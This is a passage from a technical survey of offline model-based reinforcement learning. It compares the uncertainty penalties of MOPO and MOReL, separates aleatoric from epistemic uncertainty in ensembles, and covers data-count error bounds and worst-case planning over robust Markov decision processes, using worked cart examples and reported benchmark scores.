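The same paper turns the theorem into a guarantee of improvement from finite data. Suppose the dataset has n independent runs of the behaviour policy. Three numbers matter: ρ, the smallest non-zero probability of any starting state; p, the smallest non-zero probability of any transition; and m, the smallest non-zero share of (discounted) time that the behaviour policy spends at any pair. If n is large enough, which means at least on the order of 1/m², then with high probability the new policy is worse than the behaviour policy by at most the search error plus a margin. Leaving out constants and logarithms, the margin is

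R / ((1 − γ)ρ√n) + γR / ((1 − γ)² p√(mn)).

With that much data, every pair that the behaviour policy ever visits appears at least mn/2 times. The detector can then count all of them as known, so the behaviour policy never reaches HALT and its hitting-time term is zero. The smallest transition probability enters because a pair can have up to 1/p possible next states, and the errors in their estimated probabilities add up.

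The margin shrinks to zero as n grows, but very slowly when some events are rare. If γ = 0.9, R = 2, a wheel breaks on 0.5% of trips, and the behaviour policy spends 1% of its time on its rarest pair, n has to be about 130 billion runs to bring the second term down to 1. In a continuous state space there is usually no smallest non-zero probability, so the result doesn't apply. Kidambi and colleagues tested their method on simulated robots with continuous states.

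### Graded penalty or cut-off

The two methods differ most on a route with a single unfamiliar step. Suppose that step has an error bound of 0.1, and that the agent then returns to familiar states, where each step gives a reward of 2. The graded penalty subtracts 1.8 once, leaving a penalised return of 18.2, so the agent takes the route. If the detector marks the step as unknown, the agent collects 2 and then goes to HALT, for a return of 2 − 18 = −16, so it stays on the known route instead. Yu and colleagues mention this as a possible advantage of their graded penalty, since a policy can take a few risky actions and then return to familiar states.

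The cut-off is better than the graded penalty where the model may be completely wrong. There, u is at its maximum of 2 and the graded penalty is 36 at every step. A route entirely on such ground gets a penalised return of −340, although no policy in this example can return less than −20. HALT counts the loss of future reward only once, and its figure of −16 is exactly the lowest possible return when the immediate reward is 2.

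A cut-off also ignores differences between known pairs. With α = 0.05, the unfamiliar route from the first example barely counts as known, so the agent values it at the full 20 and chooses it over the certain return of 10, although the real return could be as low as 7.6. With α = 0.02, the route is unknown and the agent rejects it. The theorem holds for both thresholds, but with α = 0.05 its error margin is 18, and the agent doesn't consider that margin when it chooses a route.

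### What the ensembles compute

Neither paper's experiments use an error estimate that meets the conditions of its theorem. In MOPO, the ensemble members are Gaussian networks, and the penalty is the largest standard deviation that any member predicts, measured by a matrix norm that combines all the predicted quantities. This penalty does not measure disagreement, because an ensemble of identical members would produce the same value, and it also rises with ordinary randomness in the environment. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that the estimate lacks theoretical guarantees, and they leave λ for the user to choose.

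In MOReL, Kidambi and colleagues train four networks with different starting weights and different orders of training data, and measure disagreement as the largest distance between any two members' mean predictions. For the three members in the cart example, this distance is 3.5 metres for the hard push and 0.2 metres for the gentle one. They treat a state-action pair as unknown if the distance exceeds a threshold, which they set at the average distance over the dataset plus a tuned number of standard deviations.

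But the pairwise distance between predictions is in metres and is not a total variation distance, so a threshold on it does not bound α. More basically, when all the members make the same mistake, the distance is zero and the state-action pair counts as known, whatever the threshold. Kidambi and colleagues also chose their settings by running policies in the real environment, which an agent restricted to a fixed dataset could not do.

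The summary review of MOPO for NeurIPS, the machine learning conference that published it, called the difference between the theory and the implementation the most important limitation. It also mentioned that the bound is loose, but still recommended acceptance for the experimental results and the novelty of the theory.

### The first benchmark results

Both groups tested their methods on D4RL, a public collection of offline datasets, with data from three simulated robots. A score of 0 matches a random policy and 100 matches an expert. MOPO did best on the "mixed" datasets, which contain the whole training history of a partly trained agent. It scored 67.5 on the hopper, compared with 49.8 for the same kind of model-based training without a penalty and at most 11.8 for the other methods.

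Narrower data gave worse results. On the hopper dataset that combines expert and mediocre runs, MOPO scored 23.7, unpenalised training scored 56.0, and imitating the data scored 111.9. If the penalty had been admissible and small on the data, MOPO should not have scored so far below imitation.

Yu and colleagues also tested whether the agent could go beyond its data. They took recordings of a half-cheetah learning to run and changed the rewards to encourage jumping as well. MOPO reached an average return of 4,017, while the best run in the data had a return of 1,809. Without the penalty, the average was −981, with a standard deviation of 5,625 across training runs. In a second test, a four-legged robot trained to run straight ahead had to run at an angle. MOPO succeeded at 30 degrees, nearly matched the best recorded run at 45, and failed at 60 and 90.

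MOReL averaged 64.4 over twelve D4RL datasets, compared with 36.6 for MOPO and 54.9 for Conservative Q-Learning, a leading method without a dynamics model. Kidambi and colleagues also varied the threshold on the hopper and compared the two returns that their theorem relates. (In these runs, an unknown action ended the run with no extra penalty, which is still a loss on a task where rewards are mostly positive.)

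| Threshold, as a multiple of the largest disagreement in the data | Pessimistic return | Real return |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1,315 | 2,082 |
| 0.2 | 2,480 | 3,244 |
| 0.5 | 3,075 | 3,360 |
| 1 | 3,543 | 3,596 |
| 5 | 3,246 | 3,028 |
| No threshold | 3,656 | 2,810 |

The pessimistic return was a lower bound on the real return for thresholds up to 1, but was too high for larger thresholds. The strictest threshold was safe, but its real return was about 1,500 lower than that of the best threshold. An offline agent would have access only to the middle column, which is highest when no threshold is used.

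### Combining the two

A preprint by Fang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), *Manifold-Constrained Energy-Based Transition Models for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, uses a cut-off far from the data and a graded penalty near them. Its dynamics model assigns each candidate next state an energy, a number that is low for plausible outcomes, instead of outputting a mean and a variance. It finds a next state by moving a candidate towards lower energy in small, noisy steps. Such a model can represent a sudden change like the edge of the dock, where a network trained on squared error tends to predict a state halfway between stopping and falling.

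Fang and colleagues train the model by contrasting real next states with false ones. Random false states would be too easy to reject, so the researchers make false states that are close to real ones by compressing real next states into 5 or 10 numbers, changing those numbers slightly, and decoding the result. The "manifold" of the title is the small set of realistic states that this compression is meant to capture. The imagined run stops if the predicted next state still has high energy. Otherwise the agent subtracts a penalty proportional to the spread of the next state's estimated value across five ensemble members.

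The theorem requires a valid error estimate only where energy is low, a weaker assumption than admissibility everywhere. The gap in return between the optimal and the learned policy is then at most twice the optimal policy's expected penalties in low-energy regions, plus 2R/(1 − γ) times the probability that the optimal policy ever enters a high-energy region. This second term does not depend on when the policy enters. In the route example, a policy certain to enter a high-energy region at step 50 adds 40 to the bound, while MOReL's hitting-time term would add 0.2.

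The cut-off is also a problem because a stopped run receives zero reward afterwards. This is cautious only if rewards are never negative, and the theorem allows negative rewards. Suppose the familiar route gives a reward of −1 per step, and an unfamiliar route gives −2 per step and has high energy. The agent rates the familiar route at −10 but the unfamiliar one at −2, because the imagined run stops after one step. It therefore chooses the unfamiliar route, whose real return is −20. If the model is exact on the familiar route, the stated bound would be zero, yet the chosen route's return is 10 lower than the familiar one's. HALT avoids this by giving the worst reward at every step from then on.

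The method averaged 80.8 on the twelve D4RL datasets, compared with 80.0 for MOBILE, an earlier method that also penalises disagreement about values, and 70.3 for MOPO. Its 0.8-point lead over MOBILE is small, given that Fang and colleagues tuned the energy threshold and the penalty weight separately for each dataset. MOPO's average is 34 points higher in this comparison than in the one by Kidambi and colleagues, which used datasets with the same names, so differences in setup can change scores by far more than 0.8 points.

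In the ablations, removing either part of the combination lowered the score on all three robots, and removing the penalty lowered it more. On the hopper's "medium" dataset, collected by a partly trained policy, the score fell from 107.0 to 93.5 without the cut-off and to 69.3 without the penalty. Energy also correlated with the model's actual error, at 0.79 in one test on half-cheetah data, but a correlation doesn't establish that the penalty is ever large enough to satisfy the premise.

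### A penalty for unfamiliar treatment

Tumay, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Guardian-regularized Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning for Smart Weaning of Mechanical Circulatory Devices*, applied a penalty of this kind to controlling a small pump that supports the heart when it cannot pump enough blood. Clinicians later reduce the pump's power in steps. The dataset covers 379 patients, with an average record of 65.5 hours. The state is one hour of 12 measurements such as blood pressure and heart rate, and each hour the agent picks one of eight pump levels.

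Patients also receive drugs and surgery that the data don't include, so their responses look very noisy. Tumay and colleagues argue that a penalty like MOPO's rises with this noise as though the model lacked knowledge, which makes the agent too cautious even in common situations. Their algorithm, CORMPO, instead estimates how densely the data cover each state and action. It subtracts λ times the shortfall from the reward when the log density is below a threshold, and adds a bonus when it is above.

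The lower bound has the same form as MOPO's, but it assumes instead that the model's error is at most a constant times the shortfall in density, plus a fixed error ε that applies everywhere. No one knows the constant or ε for a real patient. With the discount and rewards of the route example, the fixed error alone lowers the guarantee by 180ε, or 9 if ε is 0.05. The bound must also subtract the bonus for staying near the data, because that bonus is not part of the real return.

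Tumay and colleagues tested the policies only in simulation, over six simulated hours in a "digital twin", a neural network trained to predict how patients respond. The main score rewards healthy blood pressure, heart rate and pulse strength. CORMPO scored 0.69, the clinicians' recorded choices 0.56, unpenalised model-based training 0.42, and MOPO 0.37. The last two differ by less than the variation between training runs, about 0.13. Imitating the clinicians scored only 0.18 on this measure but had the best weaning score, twice CORMPO's.

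In a separate test on synthetic data, adding noise to 80% of the recorded transitions lowered MOPO's score by about 11% and unpenalised training's by 4%, while it barely changed CORMPO's. This fits the argument about noise. But CORMPO also changes the reward to favour gradual weaning, so the density penalty may not account for all of its advantage.

The digital twin is a model learned from patient records, so all of these scores are model returns, and a policy that exploited the twin's errors would also score well. The twin is least reliable where data are scarcest, which is when the pump is at low power and the patient is unstable. Tumay and colleagues designed their own clinical measures from existing device guidance, and intensive care doctors had not yet reviewed them.

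## What changes when the environment is random?

The lower bounds that Yu et al. and Kidambi et al. proved also hold in random environments if the agent can bound its model's error. But both groups tested their methods on deterministic D4RL robots, where the same action in the same state always has the same result. Randomness makes the model's error harder to measure and changes what the agent can infer about it from an ensemble's predictions.

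### From a point to a distribution

In a deterministic environment, one recorded action shows exactly where that action leads from that state. The model's error there is the distance between the predicted next state and the recorded one. Lu, Ball and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting Design Choices in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, use the square of this distance to judge penalties, and they justify that choice only for deterministic dynamics.

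If the cart's wheels slip, the recorded position is one draw from a distribution. Even an exact model would usually predict a different position, and a model that predicts the recorded one may be wrong about the other positions the push could have led to. The error is now a distance between the model's distribution and the true one, which the agent never observes directly.

Safety checks also require more computation for the same reason. Li and Bastani (2019), in *Robust Model Predictive Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Dynamics*, let a robot follow a learned policy only if a backup controller could still bring it to a safe stop from the next state. With known deterministic dynamics, one simulated run of the backup controller is enough to check this. With random dynamics, each run comes out differently, so their check simulates many runs, fits a box around the simulated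 states at each time step, and tests whether the boxes stay within the safe region. Even though Li and Bastani assume that the dynamics and the noise distribution are known, safety holds only with high probability, and there is a further small chance that the check is wrong. A simpler check that only counted failures would need 299 runs without a failure to show with 95% confidence that the failure probability is below 1%, because 0.99²⁹⁹ is just under 0.05.

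Ensemble members can also agree on the average outcome and still be wrong about its spread. Suppose a medium push leaves the cart half a metre short of the stop on average, with a standard deviation of 0.25 metres, so that about 2.3% of pushes send it off the dock. If every member predicts the right average but a standard deviation of 0.1 metres, the predicted chance of a fall is less than one in a million. The members agree completely, but if the penalty for a fall is 20, their predictions miss an expected loss of about 0.46 per push.

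The predicted distribution can also have the wrong shape. Suppose a gust moves the cart one metre left or right with equal probability. A Gaussian network can match the average of 0 and the standard deviation of 1, but it puts 38% of the probability within half a metre of the centre, where the cart never ends up. More data will not fix this, because a Gaussian has only one peak. Chua and colleagues call Gaussian outputs reasonable on the assumption that the randomness has a single peak.

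*Decomposition of Uncertainty in Bayesian Deep Learning for Efficient and Risk-sensitive Learning* (Depeweg, Hernández-Lobato and colleagues, 2017) avoids that assumption by giving the network an extra random input, so that the same state and action can lead to separate clusters of outcomes. When trained on 750 noisy points, each of which followed either 10 sin x or 10 cos x with equal probability, such a network learned both branches.

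### Splitting the variance

Let member i predict a mean μᵢ and a variance σᵢ². If the agent picks a member at random and then draws an outcome from it, the variance of the outcome is

total variance = average of the σᵢ² + variance of the μᵢ.

This is because the average squared outcome under member i is σᵢ² + μᵢ². Averaging this over the members and subtracting the square of the overall mean gives the average of the σᵢ² plus the variance of the μᵢ, since the variance of the μᵢ is the average of the μᵢ² minus the square of the overall mean. Depeweg and colleagues treat the average of the variances as aleatoric uncertainty and the variance of the means as epistemic uncertainty.

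Strictly, the averages should run over the posterior distribution, which gives each possible model its probability given the data. *Variational Uncertainty Decomposition for In-Context Learning* (2025) points out that sampling from this distribution can take too much computation to be practical. A handful of trained networks roughly approximates the posterior, but a poor approximation can put uncertainty in the wrong category. When Depeweg and colleagues compared several approximations, the one they chose split the uncertainty similarly to a computationally demanding reference method, but others did not.

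The variance of the means also misses some disagreements. If one member predicts a standard deviation of 0.1 and another predicts 1, both with mean 0, the variance of the means is zero. Depeweg and colleagues therefore give a second version based on entropy, a measure of how spread out a distribution is. It subtracts the average entropy of the members' predictions from the entropy of their mixture, and the result is positive whenever the members' distributions differ. But entropy is hard to estimate when the members predict many quantities.

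### What each penalty punishes

In a simple example, an ensemble has two members and the agent has two possible actions. The first action yields +1 or −1 with equal probability, and both members have learned the mean and spread of that outcome. The second action does not appear in the data.

| | Coin flip | Unseen action |
|---|---|---|
| Members' means | 0 and 0 | +0.5 and −0.5 |
| Members' predicted standard deviations | 1 and 1 | 0.1 and 0.1 |
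| Average predicted variance | 1 | 0.01 |
| Variance of the means | 0 | 0.25 |
| Largest predicted standard deviation | 1 | 0.1 |
| Largest distance between means | 0 | 1 |
| Standard deviation of the mixture | 1 | 0.51 |

The last three rows are penalties that Lu and colleagues compare. The largest predicted standard deviation, which MOPO uses as its penalty, is ten times as large for the coin flip as for the unseen action. The largest distance between means, which MOReL uses to measure disagreement, penalizes only the unseen action. The standard deviation of the mixture combines both kinds of uncertainty but still penalizes the coin flip about twice as much as the unseen action.

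The choice of penalty can change which action the agent takes. Suppose the coin flip and the unseen action each give a reward of 0.6 plus their outcome, while a familiar action gives a certain reward of 0.3 and has no penalty. With λ = 1, MOPO's penalty reduces the value of the coin flip to −0.4 and that of the unseen action to 0.5, so the agent tries the unseen action. A penalty on the distance between means leaves the coin flip at 0.6 and reduces the unseen action to −0.4, so the agent flips the coin. A penalty on the standard deviation of the mixture reduces the coin flip to −0.4 and the unseen action to 0.09, so the agent chooses the familiar action.

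An agent that wants the highest expected return should flip the coin, because the coin's average reward is 0.6 and more data would not change that. The unseen action's reward is unknown. The two members' predictions for it hardly overlap, so the total variation distance between them is almost 1, and at least one member must be at least half that distance from the truth. Disagreement therefore gives a lower bound on the worst member's error, but an admissible error estimator must give an upper bound.

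On deterministic robots the choice of penalty matters less. Lu and colleagues trained models on half-cheetah data from one policy and tested them on data from others. The rank correlation between the penalty and the model's squared error was 0.78 for MOPO's penalty, 0.79 for the largest distance between means and 0.82 for the standard deviation of the mixture. This is probably because, without noise, a network's errors come only from its imperfect fit, so the variance it learns to predict also indicates model error. Such benchmarks can't show how a penalty will behave when real noise dominates the predicted variance.

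### Following uncertainty through a run

An agent that plans several steps ahead needs a way to combine the members' predictions over time. Chua and colleagues' algorithm, PETS (probabilistic ensembles with trajectory sampling), moves 20 copies of the current state, called particles, through the same candidate sequence of actions. At each step, one of the five members predicts a Gaussian for a particle's next state, and the planner draws the next state from it at random. The planner scores the sequence by the particles' average reward, generates new sequences similar to the best ones, and repeats. The agent then carries out only the first action of the best sequence before planning again.

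In one variant, each particle gets a new random member at every step. In the other, it keeps the same member for the whole run, which can make the particles spread much farther apart. Suppose one member predicts that each push carries the cart 0.1 metres farther than the ensemble's average, another predicts 0.1 metres less, and wheel slip adds noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 metres. After 25 pushes, the noise contributes a variance of 25 × 0.01 = 0.25 in both variants. If particles keep their members, half of them are about 2.5 metres ahead of the average and half are about 2.5 metres behind, which adds 6.25 to the variance. If they change members, the differences mostly cancel and add only 0.25. If a hazard starts two metres beyond the average position, about 42% of the particles that keep their members end up in it, compared with about 0.2% of those that change.

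Keeping the same member throughout a rollout assumes that the environment follows one fixed rule and that each member is a candidate for that whole rule. If the real cart goes 0.1 metres farther than predicted on one push, it will do so on the next. Drawing a new member at each step treats the model's error as new noise each time, which can badly understate the risk of being consistently wrong. However, Kurutach and colleagues found that it prevents a policy from repeatedly exploiting one member's errors.

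Keeping each particle with the same member also lets the planner separate the two kinds of uncertainty at any later step. The average variance among particles that share a member measures aleatoric uncertainty, and the variance between the members' averages measures epistemic uncertainty. With 20 particles and five members, however, each average is taken over only four particles, so the epistemic estimate also includes about a quarter of the noise variance.

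Chua and colleagues found in their experiments that the choice of model mattered more than the method of propagating uncertainty. They also tried fitting a single Gaussian to the particles after every step, which was competitive on simple tasks but unreliable on half-cheetah. Because PETS averages the rewards, it neither penalizes nor rewards either kind of uncertainty, and would value the coin flip and the unseen action equally.

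If an agent can learn during the run, keeping the member has another effect. In *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism*, Ni, Derman and colleagues (2026) study a choice between two arms that each give a random reward of 1 or 0. The dataset covers only one arm, which gives a reward of 1 half the time. Their ensemble's disagreement was about ten times larger on the unseen arm, even though the recorded arm's rewards are as random as 0-or-1 rewards can be. With a large enough penalty on disagreement, the agent always chooses the recorded arm.

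Ni and colleagues instead train an agent with memory and without a penalty, and use the same ensemble member throughout each imagined run. Suppose half the members predict that the unseen arm pays 80% of the time and half predict 20%. Over 100 pulls, the recorded arm pays 50 on average. An agent could try the unseen arm ten times and then commit to the better one. If ten pulls were always enough to tell which was better, it would earn 80 in the good case and 2 + 45 = 47 in the bad one, or 63.5 on average. If the simulator drew a new member for every pull, the unseen arm would pay half the time regardless of earlier results, and the agent would learn nothing by trying it.

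In their experiments, this agent did slightly worse than a cautious one when the unseen arm was bad and much better when it was good. The full algorithm stops an imagined run when the models disagree too much, and it performed about as well as leading conservative methods on 33 offline datasets. But it relies on bad trials being tolerable, which is reasonable when a bad trial loses one payment and much less so when it sends a cart off a dock.

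### Avoiding both kinds of uncertainty, or only one

An agent may have good reason to avoid risk from chance as well as risk from ignorance, since it matters little which of them caused a catastrophe. Rigter, Lacerda and Hawes (2022), in *One Risk to Rule Them All*, propose an offline algorithm, 1R2R, that is averse to both. One of its measures of risk is the conditional value at risk, the average of the worst outcomes, such as the worst 10%.

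At each imagined step, 1R2R draws a set of possible next states from the ensemble, choosing a member at random for each draw. It estimates each candidate's value and reweights the candidates so that low-value states become more likely. With the worst-10% measure and 20 candidates, it would pick one of the two worst. The agent then trains on these pessimistic transitions and the real data. Candidates vary widely if the members disagree or the environment is noisy, so either kind of uncertainty lowers an action's value.

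Rigter and colleagues prove this for a simple case in which the state is a single number, the members' means are normally distributed with standard deviation σ_E, every member predicts the same standard deviation σ_A, and value changes by K per unit of state. The average of the worst 10% is then

value at the mean next state − 1.75 × |K| × √(σ_A² + σ_E²).

With K = 1, the formula subtracts 1.75 for the coin flip and 0.89 for the unseen action. The coin flip can't yield less than −1, so the bell-curve assumption overstates its risk.

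1R2R applies its risk measure at every step, which is much more cautious than applying it once to the total reward. Suppose the measure is the average of the worst 10% of outcomes, and each of 25 steps adds independent Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 to the reward. The total has a standard deviation of 0.5, so applying the measure once gives a value 0.88 below the mean. Applying it at every step subtracts 0.175 each time, or 4.4 in all. Rigter and colleagues judged every algorithm on the total reward in random environments, and they tuned the risk parameter by running policies in the real environment.

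The algorithm was tested on converting currency at a random exchange rate before a deadline, and on choosing doses of two HIV drugs whose effects vary randomly. Each worst-10% score is the average over the worst tenth of runs.

| | Currency, worst 10% | Currency, average | HIV, worst 10% | HIV, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1R2R | 64.0 | 78.8 | 53.9 | 73.5 |
| 1R2R without risk aversion | 31.4 | 99.7 | 41.2 | 56.7 |
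| 1R2R with a single model | 61.3 | 80.1 | 47.3 | 64.3 |
| MOPO | 55.0 | 64.7 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

On the currency task, risk aversion doubled the worst-10% score and lowered the average by about a fifth. A single model did almost as well as the ensemble, which suggests that most of the risk came from the exchange rate itself. On the HIV task, results varied a lot between training runs when either the ensemble or risk aversion was removed, so the differences from the full method are less certain.

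Rigter and colleagues also added random forces to two of the D4RL robots. 1R2R did well on most datasets from a partly trained policy, but several methods with no risk aversion beat it on the datasets that mixed expert and mediocre runs. Implicit Q-Learning, a model-free method that is strong on the deterministic robots, did very badly on most of the random tasks. Rigter and colleagues conclude that researchers should not rely on deterministic benchmarks alone.

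An online agent may want to avoid aleatoric uncertainty but seek out epistemic uncertainty, because visiting an unfamiliar state gives it new data while flipping a familiar coin again does not. *Mind the Uncertainty* (Vlastelica, Blaes and colleagues, 2023) adds a penalty for aleatoric uncertainty to the planner's cost and subtracts a bonus for epistemic uncertainty. With both weights at 1, the cost of the coin flip rises by 1 and the cost of the unseen action falls by a net 0.4.

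Vlastelica and colleagues measure aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty separately. For aleatoric uncertainty, they average the members' predicted variances over the particles. For epistemic uncertainty, they also follow a path of mean predictions and compare all the members' outputs at the same point on it. Noise spreads the particles out, so comparing members at different particles would count some of that noise as disagreement. They compare the predicted variances as well as the means, so the measure also captures cases where members agree on the mean but not the variance.

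A bonus for exploring unfamiliar states is dangerous on its own, so the planner also uses the spread of the particles to estimate the probability of entering a forbidden region. It adds a large penalty whenever that probability exceeds a set limit, whatever the source of the uncertainty. One test environment has three bridges over lava. The shortest is exposed to random gusts, another has neither walls nor wind, and the longest has walls. An agent can learn to cross the bridge without walls or wind, but practice won't remove the gusts on the shortest one.

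Separating epistemic from aleatoric uncertainty also helps an agent decide which data to collect. Depeweg and colleagues compared choosing new data points by epistemic uncertainty with choosing them by total uncertainty. On a simulated system with complicated noise, the average test log-likelihood after 150 rounds was 1.18 with epistemic uncertainty and 0.57 with total uncertainty. On the sine-and-cosine problem, where both measures rose in the same places, the results were about the same.

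### How much data bounds the error

None of these measures is a proven upper bound on the model's error. If there are finitely many states, one can get such a bound by counting. Suppose the dataset contains n visits to a state-action pair that has S possible next states, and the model predicts each next state with its recorded frequency. Then the distance d between the predicted and true distributions, which here is the sum of the absolute differences in probability, satisfies

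probability that d ≥ ε is at most (2ˢ − 2) × exp(−nε²/2).

This is the L1 concentration inequality. Its proof applies Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on averages of independent draws, to each set of next states. The recorded frequency of any given set exceeds its true probability by ε/2 or more with probability at most exp(−nε²/2). The distance d can reach ε only if this happens for at least one of the 2ˢ − 2 sets that are neither empty nor complete.

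With ten possible next states, an error of at most 0.1 with 95% confidence requires n = 200 × ln(1,022/0.05), or about 2,000 visits to each state-action pair. If the agent knew that the environment was deterministic, one visit would be enough. For the bound to hold at 1,000 pairs simultaneously, each pair needs about 3,400 visits. Reducing the error from 0.1 to 0.01 takes 100 times as much data.

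Solving the inequality for ε gives an error estimate u that MOPO's theorem can use. At 95% confidence for a single pair with ten possible next states, u = √(19.85/n), capped at 2, its value when there are no data. In the earlier route example, the agent switched to the unfamiliar route once u fell below 0.056, which would take about 6,400 visits to every pair along that route.

The inequality requires more data than necessary when events are rare. Estimating the shuttling cart's risk of a broken wheel with d below 0.01, which means an error below 0.005 in the probability of a breakage, requires about 74,000 trips. But if no wheel breaks in 598 trips, one can already be 95% confident that this probability is below 0.005. Sharper inequalities that take the observed frequencies into account can reduce the number of trips required.

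Counting does not work in a continuous state space, because the agent almost never visits exactly the same state twice. It has to generalise from similar states, and a bound then requires an assumption about which models are possible. Suppose the agent has a list of M candidate models, one of which is the true dynamics, and selects the one that gives the recorded transitions the highest probability. This is maximum likelihood. If the dataset has n independent transitions in total, then with probability at least 1 − δ,

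average of d² over the data distribution ≤ 8 ln(M/δ) / n.

The proof compares each candidate P with the true dynamics P*. Let h² be the sum of (√P − √P*)² over all next states, averaged over the data distribution. The likelihood ratio is the probability of the data under P divided by their probability under P*. The expected value of its square root is (1 − h²/2)ⁿ, which is at most exp(−nh²/2). By Markov's inequality, the probability that P fits the data at least as well as P* is also at most exp(−nh²/2). Summing this limit over the M candidates shows that, with probability at least 1 − δ, no candidate with h² above 2 ln(M/δ)/n can have the highest likelihood. The bound follows because, at every state and action, d² is at most four times the sum of (√P − √P*)² over next states.

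With a million candidates and 95% confidence, about 13,400 transitions in total bring the average of d² down to 0.01. The number of transitions needed grows with the logarithm of the number of candidates and doesn't depend on the number of states. Neural networks with 250,000 weights stored as 32-bit numbers also form a finite class, but the logarithm of its size is about 5.5 million, so the same accuracy would take more than four billion transitions.

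This bound holds on average over the data, not at every point, because the likelihood depends only on the recorded transitions. A model can be badly wrong about a rare action and lose very little likelihood. If an action accounts for one transition in 10,000, an average d² of 0.01 would allow a d² of 100 for that action. Since d² can never exceed 4, the bound gives no information about that action. If an action is missing from the data, the model's predictions for it don't affect the likelihood. Ni and colleagues therefore treat the maximum-likelihood model as undefined outside the data.

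The bound is therefore not an admissible error estimator, but it can still limit the error of a policy that stays near the data. If a policy visits every pair at most C times as often as the data do, its average d is at most √C times the root-mean-square d over the data. If that root-mean-square is 0.1 and C = 4, the policy's average error is at most 0.2. If C = 400, the limit is 2, which is vacuous.

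The list of models must also include the true one. If a gust moves the cart one metre left or right, no Gaussian network can represent the true distribution. Even with unlimited data, every member of the ensemble could settle on a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Their disagreement would then be zero, but their total variation distance from the truth would still be at its maximum.

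## What does planning against the worst plausible model guarantee?

The maximum-likelihood bound limits a model's error only on average over the data, but that is enough to define a set of models that all fit the data reasonably well. With the max-min objective, an agent scores each policy by its lowest return under any model in the set and chooses the policy with the highest score. Scoring the cart's policies by their lowest return under three ensemble members was a small case of this.

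Uehara and Sun (2021), in *Pessimistic Model-based Offline Reinforcement Learning under Partial Coverage*, justify this with much the same chain of comparisons as in MOPO's theorem. Let W(π) be the lowest return of policy π under any model in the set. If the set contains the true dynamics, W(π) is never higher than the real return, so the policy π̂ with the highest W satisfies, for every other policy π,

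real return of π̂ ≥ W(π̂) ≥ W(π).

So the chosen policy's real return can be lower than π's by at most the amount that π's worst-case return underestimates its real return. This bound does not depend on how much the set underestimates other policies. If the cart's true dynamics were among the three members, the agent's chosen policy would be guaranteed a real return of at least 3.3, because the gentle policy's worst case is 3.3.

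We still need to find a set of models that contains the true one but is small enough for W to be useful, and then compute the minimum over that set.

### Robust decision processes

The theory of this objective is older than its use with learned models. In 2005, Garud Iyengar, and separately Arnab Nilim and Laurent El Ghaoui, studied Markov decision processes whose transition probabilities are known only to within some tolerance. These are called robust Markov decision processes. The problem is easy to solve if each state-action pair has its own set of possible next-state distributions and the worst one can be picked at each pair independently. Such a set is called sa-rectangular. The worst case then breaks up into single steps, and the value function satisfies

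V(s) = max over actions a of [r(s, a) + γ × (lowest average of V(s′) under any distribution allowed at s, a)].

An agent can sometimes plan against the worst plausible model by dynamic programming, as in an ordinary Markov decision process. *Dynamic Programming-Compatible Uncertainty Sets in Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2024) proves that, in general, this works only if the set of plausible models is sa-rectangular, meaning that the worst case can be chosen independently for each state and action, or s-rectangular, meaning that it can be chosen independently for each state but not necessarily for each action.

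Independence can make the worst case much worse than anything the agent believes possible. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Grand-Clément, 2026) gives an example, adapted here to the cart. At a junction, the cart goes left or right, reaches a dock, and then returns to the junction. One dock is always full and gives a reward of 1, and the other is always empty, but nobody knows which is which, so there are two possible models. With γ = 0.9, the best policy without memory tosses a coin at every visit and has a return of 2.37 under both models. If the cart instead tosses a coin only on the first visit, learns which dock is full, and always goes there afterwards, the return is 4.29. If the set of models is made sa-rectangular, the results of going left and going right vary independently. The set then includes a model in which both docks are empty, so every policy has a worst-case return of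 zero.

The example also shows that planning against a set of models may require a policy with memory, which an ordinary decision process never does. But the advantage of memory is easily lost. If the set also includes a model in which each dock is full half the time at random, every policy's worst case is at most 2.37, because under that model a policy can learn nothing useful from past observations.

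Keeping the set as it is avoids the extra caution but can make the computation intractable. Even finding the worst-case return of one fixed policy can be NP-hard, at least as hard as a large class of problems for which nobody knows a fast method. The proof that Grand-Clément presents uses the problem of finding a round trip that visits every town on a road map exactly once. The towns are states, the roads are the allowed transitions, and the only reward comes from being in the home town. In every allowed model, as much traffic must enter each town as leaves it. Under the worst model, each return home takes as long as possible, and the return reaches its lowest conceivable value only if a full round trip exists. A fast method for computing the worst case would therefore also solve the round-trip problem quickly.

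Cohen and Hutter (2020) raise a different objection in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*. This line of work assumes that the transition probabilities are approximately known everywhere, but an agent could only learn them everywhere by visiting the failure states it is supposed to avoid.

### When a penalty is a softened worst case

The max-min objective, which changes the dynamics, is closer to the methods of Yu and colleagues and Kidambi and colleagues than *RAMBO-RL* (Rigter, Lacerda and Hawes, 2022) suggests. The paper contrasts the two approaches by describing those methods as changing only the reward.

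MOReL's pessimistic process is the worst case over an sa-rectangular set of models. This set allows only the learned model's prediction at known state-action pairs and any transition at unknown ones, including a move to HALT, a state that gives the worst reward forever. Moving to HALT is therefore the worst choice at every unknown pair.

MOPO's penalised return is a lower bound on the worst-case return over all distributions within distance u(s, a) of the model's prediction. The penalty λu assumes that every error lowers the return as much as possible, whereas the worst case uses the next states' actual values. This is why the unfamiliar route with u = 0.1 had a penalised return of 2 but a worst-case return of 7.6.

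A penalty can also be exactly equal to a softened worst case. Suppose the search for a bad model may use any distribution p over next states, but has to pay for moving away from the model's prediction p̂. It minimises

average of V(s′) under p + (1/θ) × KL(p, p̂),

where KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far p is from p̂, and θ sets how cheap it is to move away. The minimum is −(1/θ) ln(average of exp(−θV(s′)) under p̂). If V(s′) is normally distributed under p̂ with mean m and variance v, this is m − θv/2. Planning against the softened worst case is then the same as keeping the model and subtracting γθv/2 from the reward. For other distributions the two agree approximately when θ is small. Ni and colleagues likewise describe a penalty on disagreement as a soft form of robustness.

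This formula uses the variance of the next state's value, which need not follow the variance of its position and also includes ordinary randomness. To penalise only disagreement, the search can reweight the ensemble members instead of the outcomes. Raising θ then moves the softened worst case from the ensemble's average return towards the worst member's. For the hard push, these are −4.1 and −20, and the softened worst case is −10.7 with θ = 0.1 and −18.9 with θ = 1. But the divergence is infinite if p includes an outcome that p̂ rules out, so no value of θ accounts for an accident that none of the members predicts.

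### Constrained pessimistic policy optimisation

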